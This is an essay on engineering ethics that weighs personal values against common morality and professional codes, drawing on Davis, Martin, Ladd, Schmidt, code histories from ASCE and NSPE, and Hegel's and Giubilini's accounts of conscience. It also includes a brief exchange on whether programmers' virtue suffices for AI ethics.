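# Personal Values in Engineering Ethics and the Demand for Specific Guidance

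## Personal values, common morality and the ethics of a profession

Engineering ethics is the set of standards engineers should follow in their work, and also the academic study of those standards. Its everyday subjects are public safety, honesty in reports and estimates, conflicts of interest, and what an engineer owes an employer who wants something dangerous or unjust. Engineering societies began writing down these standards in the nineteenth century, and philosophers took up the subject in the 1970s. According to the personal-values approach, engineers should settle ethical questions in their work mainly by their own values or conscience, and should turn down projects they judge wrong. Critics reply that this approach ignores the values engineers share as members of a profession and gives them no specific, usable guidance.

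In *Why Professional Ethics?*, the opening chapter of a textbook, Harris, Pritchard and Rabins describe an engineer named Jane who refuses to design military hardware because she believes that war is immoral. Suppose that her firm has won a defense contract and has put her on the project. By her own values, she should refuse. Common morality, the set of moral rules that bind everybody, is less clear. It forbids killing, but most people who accept that rule also think a country may arm itself, and Jane may have promised, when she took the job, to do whatever work came in. By those rules she may ask for a transfer or resign, but she may not lie about her reasons or quietly do the job badly. Engineering codes do not ban weapons work, so by the standards of her profession she may accept the assignment, and if she does, she must do it competently and report on it honestly.

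### Three senses of "ethics"

People use the word "ethics" for all of this, which makes it hard to see that Jane faces several sets of standards. Michael Davis, a philosopher who has written about engineering codes since the 1980s, separates three senses of the word in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Engineering and ethics* (1998). In the first, "ethics" means ordinary morality, and engineering ethics is ordinary moral rules applied to engineering. In the second, it means the branch of philosophy that tries to understand morality as a rational undertaking, and engineering ethics is a piece of moral theory. In the third, it means special standards of conduct that govern the members of a group because they are members. Engineering ethics in this sense resembles a legal system with a limited jurisdiction. It applies only to engineers and includes the interpretation and justification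 of the rules as well as the rules themselves.

Davis thinks that when most professionals talk about their ethics, they mean the special standards. Davis (2014) points out in *Professional Ethics without Moral Theory* that architects have an ethical obligation to advocate sustainable building and nurses do not, though nobody thinks nurses are morally worse for it. He adds that people learn standards of this kind by learning the work, not from parents, playmates or religion.

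Professional ethics, then, consists of special standards of conduct that bind the members of a profession because they are members. Common morality consists of the moral rules that apply to everyone whatever their job, such as not killing, not deceiving and keeping promises. Personal values are a person's own moral, religious and other convictions, which others in the same job need not share. Davis's three senses include no separate category for these. A conviction that Jane holds for herself is neither a standard for all reasonable people nor a standard for engineers, which suggests why he is wary of basing engineering ethics on it.

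Jane might not accept the label "personal", however. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins define common morality as the moral beliefs that almost everyone shares, which excludes pacifism. Davis (2017), in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, instead defines morality as the standards that people would endorse at their most reasonable, whatever they believe today. By that definition, Jane can say that war is wrong for everyone and that most people have not yet realized it. Whether her refusal rests on personal values or on common morality then depends on whether she is right about war, which her employer cannot find out by asking how many of her colleagues agree.

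### Where the three come apart

Personal values mostly agree with common morality, but they differ from it where common morality is unclear or changing. Harris and his co-authors imagine a civil engineer with strong environmental commitments whose client wants a design that would damage a wetland. Common morality may well include some duty to protect nature, but it doesn't settle how much wetland damage a project justifies, so the engineer has to rely on personal commitments. Personal values can also be less strict than common morality. Luegenbiehl and Davis's teaching module *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (1992) describes a junior engineer, Winslow Fendrucker, whose supervisor asks him to "work the data over" until the test results for a juicing device match her hopes for it. If Fendrucker shares those hopes and believes that a good product excuses some polishing of the numbers, his personal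 values permit him to deceive readers of the analysis, which common morality forbids.

Jane's case shows how personal values can be stricter than professional ethics. Another case in the same textbook shows the reverse. Mary, a civil engineer, will not help design a project that she thinks is contrary to sustainable development, a principle in the code of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE). She may doubt the principle herself, but she follows it at work because it is one of her profession's standards. Both women decline a project, but Mary can point to a rule that her colleagues have also accepted.

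Professional ethics can forbid what common morality allows, such as competing on price. Nobody thinks a roofer does wrong by offering to do a job for less than the roofer down the street. But until 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US body, treated competitive bidding by engineers as a breach of its code. According to a history of the code (NSPE, 2026), the society defended the ban by arguing that price competition would push engineers to cut corners on safety. The US Supreme Court held that the ban was an unlawful restraint of trade, and the society removed it. A rule can belong to a profession's ethics and still be a bad rule, or one that serves the profession's members better than it serves the public.

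The current code still contains a less suspect example, the rule that engineers who make public statements must include all relevant and pertinent information. Davis, in the encyclopedia entry *Codes of Ethics*, observes that other people, including politicians and lobbyists, have no such duty, and that this is why the public can trust an engineer's statement in a way it cannot trust theirs. Even so, the gap between professional ethics and common morality is probably narrower in engineering than in law. Harris and his co-authors recall lawyers whose client had told them where he buried his victims, and who would not tell a murdered girl's father because of their duty of confidentiality.

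### What a profession is, and what its code contains

Davis defines a profession as a group of people in one occupation who have chosen to organize themselves to make their living in open service of a moral ideal. They must use morally permissible means and hold themselves to more than "law, market, morality, and public opinion" already require. Thieves therefore cannot form a profession, however skilled and well organized they are. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins accept the definition but note that the evidence for it is informal, since Davis arrived at it through about two decades of conversation with professionals and other philosophers.

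Engineering counts as a profession on this account. It is a borderline case on a sociologist's checklist, which includes long training, control over who may practice and autonomy at work, because people in the United States can do many kinds of engineering without a license. A state board can revoke a license, but most American engineers don't have one. Davis holds that the standards bind them anyway, because anyone who claims to be an engineer benefits when other engineers keep those standards and in fairness should keep them too.

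A code of ethics is a professional body's written statement of how its members should act. Davis classes the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) as organizational because in form it covers only IEEE members, whereas a professional code in the strict sense covers everyone in the profession. Most engineering codes share two provisions, and much of the argument about engineers' consciences concerns them. The paramount clause puts the safety, health and welfare of the public first. It is the first canon of the NSPE code, which requires engineers to "Hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." The faithful-agent duty requires engineers to serve each employer or client loyally, and the fourth canon of the same code words it as acting "as faithful agents or trustees". ASCE (2011) compared the codes of American engineering societies and found the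 faithful-agent duty in ten of them.

Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that ordinary morality lets a parent drive a child to school, although one more car on the road slightly raises the chance that somebody dies. Ordinary morality also lets people give extra weight to those close to them. An engineer under the paramount clause may not weigh public safety against an employer's interests as freely, although who counts as "the public" is harder to settle. The clause also sets engineers apart from doctors and lawyers, who owe their first duty to the patient or client.

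### From the client first to the public first

ASCE's leaders in the nineteenth century doubted that they needed a code. In 1877 the society's secretary, Gabriel Leverich, proposed a resolution that would have made it unprofessional for engineers to stay in a post where their employers overruled them on matters of serious risk to life and property. Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, reports that the board rejected the idea as unneeded at best and an insult at worst, because it regarded professional conduct as a matter of personal honor. The board instead passed a resolution calling it "inexpedient" for the society to tell members what their duties were in private professional matters. In effect, it adopted the personal-values approach and assumed that every respectable engineer's values would put the public first.

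Codes arrived a generation later. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), a forerunner of the IEEE, adopted one on March 8, 1912. Under clause B.3, the engineer was to consider "the protection of a client's or employer's interests his first professional obligation". ASCE followed on September 2, 1914, with six articles on dealings with clients and fellow engineers. Article 1 made it unprofessional to act for a client "otherwise than as a faithful agent or trustee". None of the articles mentioned the public. Hoke's explanation is that the members still thought the public's welfare was best left to personal honor.

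Davis (2001), in *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics*, calls it a myth that the early codes put clients ahead of the public, though histories of the subject often conclude that they did. The rest of the 1912 text partly supports him. Clause A.2 told an engineer who found an enterprise to be of questionable character to "sever his connections with it as soon as practicable", and clause B.7 made it a duty to try to remedy dangerous defects. But B.7 told him to take those defects to his client or employer, and no clause supported going to an outside authority if they ignored him.

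By 1924 the American Association of Engineers had already reversed the order. Its code called engineers' duty to the public welfare "paramount", placing it above every other obligation. Luegenbiehl and Davis judge that this code, like other early attempts at reform, achieved little. The larger societies moved slowly, and in 1947 all eight major engineering organizations adopted or assented to a common code from the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body. When the AIEE revised its own code along those lines in 1950, it used much weaker wording than "paramount". The new text called for "due regard" for the life and health of the public and of employees, as Herkert records in *Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers*.

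ASCE adopted the words "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" in 1976, and the Engineers' Council approved nearly the same words as its first canon on October 5, 1977. Under the guidelines accompanying the 1977 canons, engineers whose judgment was overruled, at risk to the public, were to inform the client or employer and also "notify other proper authority", as appropriate, a provision the 1912 code had lacked. The IEEE adopted "paramount" later. An earlier version of its code called only for decisions "consistent with" public safety, health and welfare, which a later version changed to "hold paramount".

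Hoke (2014) considers a case in which an engineer finds that a company's waste disposal breaks environmental law. The company accepts her report and reminds her that she signed a confidentiality agreement. She suspects that the company will do nothing and that the public may suffer, but she keeps quiet. In Hoke's view, the engineer's silence might have been acceptable under the 1914 code but would violate the paramount clause of the 2014 code. The faithful-agent duty survived the century almost word for word, but it became subordinate to that clause.

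Members of ASCE commonly assumed that the paramount clause outranked the other canons of the old code, but ASCE (2021) conceded that the code did not make this clear. The society's present *Code of Ethics*, announced in 2020, lists responsibilities to five groups in order of priority: society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. Protecting public health, safety and welfare takes precedence over everything else. For an engineer in Mary's position, the code now ranks sustainable development, in the second group, above her client's wishes, in the fourth. It still does not settle whether Jane should work on weapons, and gives her only a duty to protect the public, which she and her employer may interpret very differently.

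### Three questions

Leverich wanted resignation to be a professional duty in at least one kind of case, and the drafters of the 1912 code wanted engineers to stay out of questionable enterprises. Neither text settles whether Jane should refuse to work on a lawful, well-run project that she judges wrong but most of her colleagues would accept, or whether her refusal would help anyone.

Another question is whether private conscience leaves out something that belongs to the profession. The ASCE board of 1877 thought it left out nothing important. Its successors wrote a code, revised it more than a dozen times and eventually put the public first. This suggests they had changed their minds, although a society can publish a code for other reasons, such as status. Hoke notes that engineers in 1913 were worried about their standing relative to doctors and lawyers.

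The last question is whether ethics must give concrete guidance at all. Professional bodies disagree on this. NSPE moved from a short set of canons in 1946 to longer rules in the 1950s and a full code in 1964, on the theory that duties must be precise enough to guide practice. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), published jointly with the Royal Academy of Engineering, offers principles that are "not rules or simple measures for decision making" and leaves the detail to the codes of individual institutions. If a professional statement can be worthwhile despite being vague, vagueness alone does not defeat the personal-values approach, and its critics have to show that an engineer who relies on conscience is worse off than one who relies on a code.

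## The case for basing engineering ethics on personal values

The personal-values approach has support from two philosophers and a structural engineer. One philosopher thinks codes leave out what gives professional work its point, the other thinks a code of ethics is a contradiction in terms, and the engineer thinks good engineering depends more on good character than on good rules. None of them says outright that engineers should settle ethical questions mainly by their own values, so what matters is how close each argument comes to that conclusion.

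### Ideals that a code cannot require

In *Meaningful Work*, Mike W. Martin (2000) argues against what he calls the "consensus paradigm", the view that professional ethics consists entirely of the requirements a profession imposes on all its members and the dilemmas that arise when those requirements conflict or are too vague to apply. Martin doesn't claim that every ethicist holds this view, but he thinks it runs through the literature unstated and undefended, partly as a legacy of Immanuel Kant's concern with universal principles. People who assume it may admire a professional's other convictions, but they disregard them as private matters.

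His opening example is David Hilfiker, a doctor who left a comfortable practice in rural Minnesota in 1983 to treat desperately poor patients in Washington, D.C. Hilfiker gave up two-thirds of his salary, helped build a housing complex for people without adequate shelter, and lived there with his family. He described the decision as a religious one. He would have broken no rule by staying in Minnesota, but nobody could explain how he practiced medicine, or why he accepted these hardships, without mentioning his religious conviction.

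Martin draws his cases from engineering as well as medicine, law and teaching, and his argument applies easily to engineers. A civil engineer with strong environmental commitments might have a client who wants to build on a wetland. The ASCE code makes her responsible for the natural environment, but it does not require her to draw up a second layout in her own time, or to leave for a worse-paid job at a firm that restores marshes. If she does these things, her commitment explains them, and an account of her conduct that mentioned only the code would miss much of what is good about it.

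Martin defines ideals as "commitments to (perceived) forms of goodness" around which a person's character forms and which do not reduce to general duties. By calling them personal he means that they shape one person's work without necessarily binding every colleague. They need not be eccentric, and Hilfiker shares his with a religious community. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ideals that are not mandatory for every member of a profession motivate, sustain and guide many professionals in their work.
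2. Many of these ideals are justified, because they benefit clients or the public, meet minimum standards of decency and respect clients' consent.
3. Professional ethics, in the sense of justified morality, covers all the values that are desirable in professionals, including those that a profession cannot demand of everyone.
4. Therefore professional ethics includes justified personal ideals as well as shared duties.

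Martin thinks professional ethics includes more than existing codes or even the ideal code that a profession ought to adopt. An engineer has time and energy for only a few ideals in a working life, so no code could reasonably require all of them, although the profession gains when different members pursue different ones. Stating a profession's ideal in general terms doesn't help much either. Everyone in medicine favors health, but Catholic physicians and practitioners of holistic medicine understand the word differently and so treat patients differently. Engineering's general ideal, which Martin describes as providing safe and efficient technology, leaves similar room for disagreement.

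Martin would keep the code, because shared standards restrain greed, secure public trust and limit misguided ideals. He calls these standards the "backbone" of professional ethics, but not the whole of it. He also admits that his view is dangerous, because fanatics could take it as permission to pursue their ideals without regard for shared duties or their organizations' legitimate authority.

A defender of the consensus paradigm can accept nearly all of this and still reject the third premise. The defender might say that Hilfiker's ideal is admirable but belongs to the ethics of a religious man who happens to be a doctor. It binds only him, so it is not professional ethics in Davis's sense, which binds every member of the profession. If this objection is right, Martin has shown only that professionals have good values in addition to their professional ethics, which nobody denied.

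Martin replies that justified personal ideals are usually more specific versions of ideals the profession already has, so they are not separate from it in the way the objection supposes. Hilfiker's religious commitment is also a commitment to the health of patients, and the wetland engineer's is a view about what safe and useful construction is. Martin adds that nobody can properly draw the line between personal and professional life without first giving personal commitments their due. This reply is good for Hilfiker and the wetland engineer but weaker for Jane, because her pacifism is not obviously a version of any ideal that engineers share, and it leads her to decline weapons work that her code permits.

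Even if the reply succeeds, Martin's conclusion does not go as far as the personal-values approach. He objects to the assumption that shared duties automatically override personal values, but he also insists that shared duties set legitimate limits. He offers no general rule for conflicts between the two and prefers to judge each case in context. His argument supports using personal values to supplement the code, most usefully on questions the code does not address: which clients to serve, how much to give and what to work on. These questions make up a large part of a career, and an engineer's choices about them are the least likely to wrong anybody.

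### Ethics as something nobody can legislate

John Ladd's argument is much more radical. The subtitle of his essay *The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics* calls that quest "An Intellectual and Moral Confusion". A teaching module, Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015), restates his case with examples from engineering. Ladd's central complaint is that people who write codes confuse ethics with law-making. Ethics is a matter of deliberating and arguing, whereas law-making is a matter of drawing up rules and enforcing them. His reasoning can take this form:

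1. A person acts ethically only by working out what is right and acting on that conclusion out of respect for it.
2. A code substitutes rules that an outside authority has laid down, and when a society attaches penalties to those rules, it converts them into something like law, which people obey from fear of punishment.
3. Professionals have no special ethics of their own, because the obligations that bind ordinary people bind them too.
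4. Therefore engineers have to settle ethical questions in their work by their own deliberation, and no code can do it for them.

Ladd accepts that ethics bears on codes, since people can use ethical principles to appraise, criticize or even defend them. But they cannot use a code to settle an ethical argument, any more than a citizen can show that a law is just by pointing out that it is the law.

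Ladd's third premise answers professionals who treat their role as an excuse. Some lawyers justify lying by pointing out that the legal system is adversarial, and Ladd replies that belonging to a profession gives nobody permission to do what would be wrong for others. This is persuasive, but Ladd's argument also requires that a profession cannot add obligations, and the example of the lying lawyer does not show that. Somebody who makes a promise acquires a duty that other people lack, without escaping any existing duty, and an engineer might acquire extra duties on joining a profession in a similar way.

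He also thinks codes have harmful side effects, whatever their status in theory. They make professionals complacent, because members come to treat a code's minimum demands as all that ethics requires. They can also make a bad practice look respectable. The module's example is the NSPE's former ban on competitive bidding, which its author attributes mainly to self-interest. And codes draw attention to the small misdeeds of individuals and away from large questions about the profession, such as who gains and who loses from new technology. The module illustrates this with the disciplinary tribunal of Puerto Rico's college of engineers and surveyors, which concentrates on bribery, conflicts of interest and disloyalty to clients more than on the social responsibilities of engineers as a group.

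These are claims about what codes cause, and the examples don't establish them. A disciplinary tribunal hears complaints against individuals, so it would probably concentrate on individual misconduct whatever document it applied. ASCE's history gives evidence both for and against Ladd, since its 1914 code was as narrow as he describes and its present code is much broader. The bidding ban is his best example, because a society did present a restraint of trade as an ethical rule.

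Judith Lichtenberg, a philosopher then at the University of Maryland, answered the central argument in *What Are Codes of Ethics For?* (1996). She takes Ladd to believe that merely articulating a code is incompatible with ethics, even without penalties. She thinks this puts too much weight on the word "ethics". If the word can only mean conduct that people choose freely, a "code of ethics" is impossible by definition, but a profession could call the same document a code of conduct and lose nothing important. A ban on murder also infringes autonomy, and nobody considers that an objection to it. Lichtenberg cares about people's motives too, but she thinks that for most purposes we are mainly interested in how they behave.

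Lichtenberg's more useful point is about how a professional can respond to a detailed rule. The professional should reflect on it, and if she comes to agree, the code and her conscience do not conflict. If she still disagrees, she can quietly disobey, or she can refuse to comply and say publicly why, which Lichtenberg calls "conscientious noncompliance". The more important the rule, the stronger the case for doing it openly. A code therefore creates a presumption in favor of compliance that a person can rebut. An engineer in 1970 who thought the ban on competitive bidding served engineers at the public's expense could have quoted a price anyway and explained why to the society, taking the code seriously while still using her own judgment.

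Lichtenberg also thinks that a stated standard can improve deliberation. She gives the example of a professor who regularly makes passes at his students and has never put into words what he is doing. If he did, he would probably feel uneasy, because he is not ignorant of any moral truth. A rule that names the conduct makes it harder for him to avoid describing it to himself. A rule could help Fendrucker in the same way, since the supervisor's phrase, "work the data over", is more comfortable than "misrepresent the test results".

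Ladd has a reply to the point about articulation, since most codes do more than articulate. Lichtenberg grants that most include sanctions, and a member who complies to avoid expulsion is not deliberating. How much this matters depends on the size of the penalty. Lichtenberg notes that the American Medical Association can expel a doctor, but only a state licensing board can stop the doctor from practicing, though a board may treat the association's code as evidence of proper practice. Most American engineers are unlicensed, and an unlicensed engineer who breaks a society's code risks little more than membership unless an employer also takes an interest. The claim that engineers obey their codes out of fear therefore seems exaggerated.

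Ladd's remaining argument is important but modest. He and Lichtenberg both leave the final decision to the individual, but they disagree about whether the code gives her a reason she did not already have. Davis's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps explain the disagreement. According to the entry, if engineering ethics is just ordinary morality applied to engineering, codes have at most an educational or heuristic role, and Ladd is nearly right. If engineering ethics means the special standards of a group, resemblance to law is part of the definition, so the resemblance cannot count as a confusion.

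### Good engineers before good rules

Structural engineers in the United States work from four main technical codes that total nearly four thousand pages. The 2006 version of the ASCE code of ethics was six pages long, and in *Changing the Paradigm for Engineering Ethics*, Jon Alan Schmidt (2014), a structural engineer, doubts that many engineers look at it regularly. He attributes this to a poor fit between rule-based ethics and how engineers think.

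Schmidt thinks that much of engineering consists of deciding what the problem is and then choosing among several acceptable answers, although engineers like to describe their work as the rational solution of technical problems. To do this they rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but that nobody can strictly prove. A structural engineer will typically divide a material's yield strength by 1.67 to set the load that a member may carry in service, and the short justification is that this number has worked before. Two engineers can follow the same design procedure and produce quite different structures.

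Schmidt borrows an account of how people acquire this kind of skill from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who in 1986 described five stages from novice to expert. A novice driver shifts gears at the speeds the instructor gave him. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine. A competent driver can work out that he is going too fast and then decide what to do about it, a proficient one senses it without working it out, and an expert simply drives. Rules matter most at the start and experience gradually replaces them. Schmidt thinks that moral skill develops in the same way, and his argument is roughly this:

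1. Engineering problems usually have several acceptable answers, and rules alone cannot pick out the best one.
2. The ethical side of engineering has the same character, because engineers must balance safety, sustainability and efficiency for people who will bear risks they did not choose.
3. The ability to strike this balance well is a settled disposition that engineers acquire through experience, and it depends on moral virtues, above all objectivity, care and honesty.
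4. Therefore ethical engineering depends mainly on the character and judgment of engineers, and codes play a supporting part.

The second premise rests on an analysis of risk. Every risk involves someone who decides to take it, someone who may be harmed and someone who expects to benefit. There is little to object to when these are all the same person, but in engineering the engineer decides, the public may be harmed and the client usually gains. Results are a poor guide to how well the engineer chose, since a designer may have been reckless even if the bridge stays up. Schmidt concludes that we should evaluate a person's lasting attitude to risks that fall on others.

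One worry is that this makes ethics a matter of taste. If the right decision is the one a good engineer would make, two engineers who both think they are good can reach opposite decisions, with no way to tell which is mistaken. Jane and a colleague who accepts the weapons project may be equally objective, caring and honest.

Schmidt denies that his view is relativist, drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre defined a practice as a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own internal goods, meaning benefits that people can get only by taking part in it. Money, power and status are external goods because people can get them in many other ways. For Schmidt, the internal goods of engineering are safety, sustainability and efficiency, and engineers share reasons for taking or refusing risks because they belong to the same practice. He also accepts David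 Miller's correction to MacIntyre that a productive activity, unlike a game such as chess, has a purpose beyond itself, and that outsiders may judge it by that purpose. Schmidt proposes that the purpose of engineering is the material well-being of all people.

The reply answers the charge of relativism by giving up the claim that the values are personal. Schmidt's engineers exercise judgment as individuals, but the standards by which they judge come from the practice and its purpose. He mentions the legal standard of care as a benchmark for good judgment, which compares an engineer's conduct with what other competent practitioners would have done in similar circumstances. He also gives Jane a better question than whether she personally dislikes war. She can ask whether the weapon serves the material well-being of everyone, including the people it might be used against. But this doesn't settle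 what she should do, since her colleague can say that deterrence also serves everyone's well-being.

Schmidt also claims that an engineer cannot be both competent and unethical. Taken literally, this makes every skilled but dishonest engineer incompetent by definition, and employers would still need another word for that engineer's technical skill. The claim is more plausible as advice about training, that engineers should learn to weigh the interests of the people at risk while learning to calculate loads. He suggests that engineers spend the first five minutes of each working day thinking about who will be affected by what they do.

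Lichtenberg's essay raises a different objection, to the saying that good people don't need codes and bad people ignore them. She points out that even a person of good character may find it hard to tell what is right, and that most people are neither saints nor villains. They stray when the temptation is strong, doing right requires a large sacrifice, and the harm to others is slight. A rule that many colleagues also follow can change those conditions. If every firm gives up a certain kind of advertising, no firm loses by it, but a firm that gives it up alone may lose customers and achieve very little, even if the people who run it have good character.

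Schmidt can accept this, since he says his account is meant to complement the codes, not replace them. His use of the Dreyfus model requires the same concession, because on that model novices need rules and even experts fall back on them in unfamiliar situations. Many engineers will face a serious ethical conflict only a few times in their careers, so on this model they are beginners at handling one, however good they are at engineering.

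### Whether moral programmers are enough

In a recent exchange in the magazine The New Atlantis, Dominic Burbidge applied the character view to programmers. His *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think* (2025) argued that the ethics of artificial intelligence has to come from the people who program it. Like Schmidt, he starts from MacIntyre. Laws against stealing apply to chess players and scientists, but they do not describe what makes somebody a good chess player or a good scientist. That depends on the norms of the activity, such as the scientist's duty to report methods honestly. Burbidge argues that programming should have norms of the same kind, and he suggests sharing code as one of them. Another is closeness to the people who will use the product, which for him means training medical and legal programmers who know the field they serve.

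He accepts hard rules and punishment for misuse, but he thinks that any ethics not centered on the practice of design will only react to harms. He also concedes that programming may not yet be a practice in MacIntyre's full sense, because it has little tradition and programmers have not done much to work out its ultimate purpose. He wants them to study philosophy so that they can do this. The weakest part of the essay is its premise that AI is a simple and limited tool, which is hard to defend now that AI systems can do more. His conclusion depends partly on this premise, because programmers' moral habits have less influence on what happens if their systems act in ways they neither chose nor foresaw.

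Brian Boyd's reply in The New Atlantis, *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* (2026), attacked the argument from within its own tradition without disputing that premise. Boyd points out that MacIntyre thought practices lead to a working ethics only inside well-ordered institutions, whose leaders have some understanding of how the work relates to a good human life. Virtuous programmers are therefore "necessary but insufficient". His example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit with plans to release its work openly. In his account, it pushed out many of the programmers who held to that ideal as it changed. Boyd wants companies that pursue profit only so far as it results from promoting human flourishing. He mentions an investment fund that backs firms with a classical-liberal outlook and a network of Catholic technologists who are founding their own firms.

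One company's history, told briefly by a critic, is weak evidence, but the objection is a good one and also applies to Schmidt. He reports MacIntyre's warning that institutions pursue external goods and will corrupt a practice whose members lack the virtues to resist, and he says that managers and clients tend to use engineering for their own ends. Yet his remedy is for individual engineers to be more resolute, and he does not explain how an engineer with sound judgment prevails over a manager who ignores it. *Ethics Is Not Enough*, a chapter on the political philosophy of engineering, makes the objection more general, arguing that ethics without politics "demands unrealistic personal heroism". The objection is weaker against Martin, who claims only that ideals belong in professional ethics, and stronger against Ladd, because an engineer who relies wholly on her own deliberation has no published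 standard to show her employer.

### Where the three arguments agree and differ

Martin, Ladd and Schmidt all deny that complying with a code makes an engineer ethical, and all require engineers to think for themselves. None of them would abolish every rule. They differ over whose values an engineer should consult and what the code is for.

| | Martin | Ladd | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer relies on | Personal ideals, alongside shared duties | Independent deliberation | Judgment formed by experience |
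| Who else should accept those values | Nobody in particular | Everyone, since the same obligations bind all people | Other engineers, because they share a practice |
| Role of the code | The backbone of professional ethics | A set of law-like rules, open to ethical criticism | Guidance that good character complements |
| Main weakness | No general rule for conflicts between ideals and duties | Assumes that a profession cannot create new duties | Leaves open what to do when good engineers disagree |

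Only Martin's argument concerns personal values in the strict sense, and he does not make them the main authority. Ladd gives the individual that authority, but for deliberating about obligations that bind everyone. Combining Martin's values with Ladd's authority, as a defender of the personal-values approach might try to do, is hard to justify. Ladd can trust individual deliberation because it concerns a common subject, on which people can argue and correct one another. If Jane's pacifism is simply her own ideal, her colleagues have nothing to correct and no reason yet to accept her conclusion as an answer to what an engineer should do. To gain Ladd's support, she has to claim that war is wrong for everybody and argue for that claim, and then she is no longer appealing to personal values.

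## Why conscience has no fixed content

Jane can tell her employer that weapons work would violate her conscience, and leave open what anybody else should do. Most people treat this as a serious reason, and many stop arguing when they hear it. But supporters of the personal-values approach need conscience to provide more than a reason others take seriously, because it can settle an engineer's questions only if it contains answers to them.

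Conscience is a person's awareness of their deepest moral convictions, and their judgment of themselves by those convictions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Conscience* (revised 2024), Alberto Giubilini describes four overlapping ways philosophers have understood it: as a way of judging one's own conduct, a source of moral beliefs, a motive for acting on those beliefs, and the set of convictions that makes somebody the person they are. An engineer in doubt needs a source of moral beliefs, and the other three ideas apply only to an engineer who already has some.

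### One missile, two consciences

Suppose Jane's firm asks her and a colleague, Daniel, to design the guidance system for a missile. Jane is a pacifist and believes she would share the guilt for every death the missile caused. Daniel's parents fled their country after a neighbor invaded it, and he believes that anyone who can help a democracy defend itself has a duty to do so. He would be ashamed to turn the job down. Both have thought about this for years and are sincere.

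Giubilini calls conscience pluralistic and compares it to "an empty box" that people can fill with any moral content. His example is abortion. Some health workers refuse to perform it on grounds of conscience, while others perform it on the same grounds because they believe women have a right to it. A manager who knows only that an engineer acted from conscience can't tell whether the engineer took the missile job or refused it.

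He also calls conscience morally neutral. Sincerely believing that something is right doesn't make it right, unless one accepts the relativist view that it does. Jane's and Daniel's sincerity doesn't help the firm's directors decide whether they should build the missile at all. They have to ask who is likely to fire it, at whom, and what would happen if nobody had it. Jane's sincerity may give them a reason to tolerate her view by letting her move to another project, but they could have that reason even if they were sure she was wrong.

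Giubilini calls conscience subjective, meaning that an appeal to it reports what a person believes, whether or not the person can justify the belief to others. When Jane says that she couldn't do the work in good conscience, she is telling her colleagues about herself. She may also think that Daniel is doing wrong, but she hasn't said so. Giubilini quotes the philosopher James Childress, who observed in 1979 that people who appeal to conscience have usually given up trying to convince others that they are objectively right.

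That observation fits some objectors better than others. Many pacifists have refused to fight and worked hard to persuade everyone else to refuse, and opponents of slavery did not think their objection was a private scruple. Jane can also try to persuade her colleagues, but they will then weigh her argument, not her sincerity. Giubilini notes that people treat their own conscience as a correct standard and other people's as a record of what those people happen to think. This may explain why Jane sees her conscience as a guide and Daniel does not.

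### Hegel on conviction

Two centuries earlier, the German philosopher Hegel made a similar complaint about Immanuel Kant's ethics in his *Philosophy of Right*. Kant held that people should do their duty because it is their duty, and that they should act only on principles that everyone could follow. Hegel admired this but thought it left people asking what their duty was. Kant's test rules out principles that contradict themselves when everyone adopts them. Hegel argued that theft fails the test only if we already assume that property ought to exist, because a world without property involves no contradiction. The missile raises the same difficulty. "Nobody should build weapons" and "everybody should help to defend their country" are both consistent as universal rules, so Jane and Daniel can't choose between them by looking for contradictions.

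Hegel thought giving up universal rules and letting conviction decide made matters worse. Every action has some good side, and a person who wants to justify it can call that side the intention. His examples include stealing to help the poor and running away from a battle to look after one's family. An engineer who hides a failed test can say he was protecting his colleagues' jobs. If sincere conviction were enough to make an action right, nobody could be a hypocrite, since hypocrites need a standard they secretly know they are breaking. Jane would also have no grounds for complaint against a manager who dismissed her out of an equally sincere belief that she was disloyal.

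Hegel distinguished two kinds of conscience. Formal conscience is a person's certainty of being right, whatever they are certain about, and he wrote that anybody who has only this is "on the verge of slipping into evil." True conscience is the disposition to will what is actually good, and it has fixed principles. Which kind a person has depends on what they are certain of, which other people can examine too, so they cannot tell from how certain they feel.

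Hegel thought that the principles conscience needs come from what he called ethical life, the laws, customs and institutions of a rational society. Without these, "Thou shalt not kill" is too vague to follow. Soldiers and executioners sometimes have a duty to kill, and the rules of their institutions specify whom they may kill and in what circumstances.

One worry is that institutions can be wicked. Hegel allowed that in corrupt times, such as the decline of Athenian democracy in Socrates' day, a person may have to fall back on private judgment. But critics such as Karl Popper accused him of leaving no room for conscience in the state. *The Dialectic of Conscience within Hegel's Philosophy of Right* (Jennings, 2010) defends him. On her reading, people with a true conscience keep the right to form their own convictions but must leave them open to criticism. They can also criticize an existing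 state by comparing it with the rational principles it is supposed to embody, although this supports reform and not radical opposition. If Jennings is right, an engineer could object on Hegel's terms to a weapon that violated her country's own laws of war, but Jane would have a harder time because she objects to the country having weapons at all.

Hegel shows convincingly that conviction alone cannot justify an action. As he describes it, formal conscience has content, often drawn from desire or impulse, so he does not show or believe that anyone's convictions are empty. He objects that a person who relies on formal conscience cannot tell good content from bad.

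### Huckleberry Finn's guilt

Huck Finn, the boy from slave-owning Missouri in Mark Twain's novel, is the standard example of a sincere conscience that is badly wrong. He is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty. He thinks of Jim as Miss Watson's property and asks himself what she ever did to deserve such treatment from him. When Jim talks about stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck is horrified and decides to paddle ashore and report him, and at once he feels "light as a feather."

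Huck doesn't turn Jim in. Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth, can't, and says the man is white. Afterwards he believes he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

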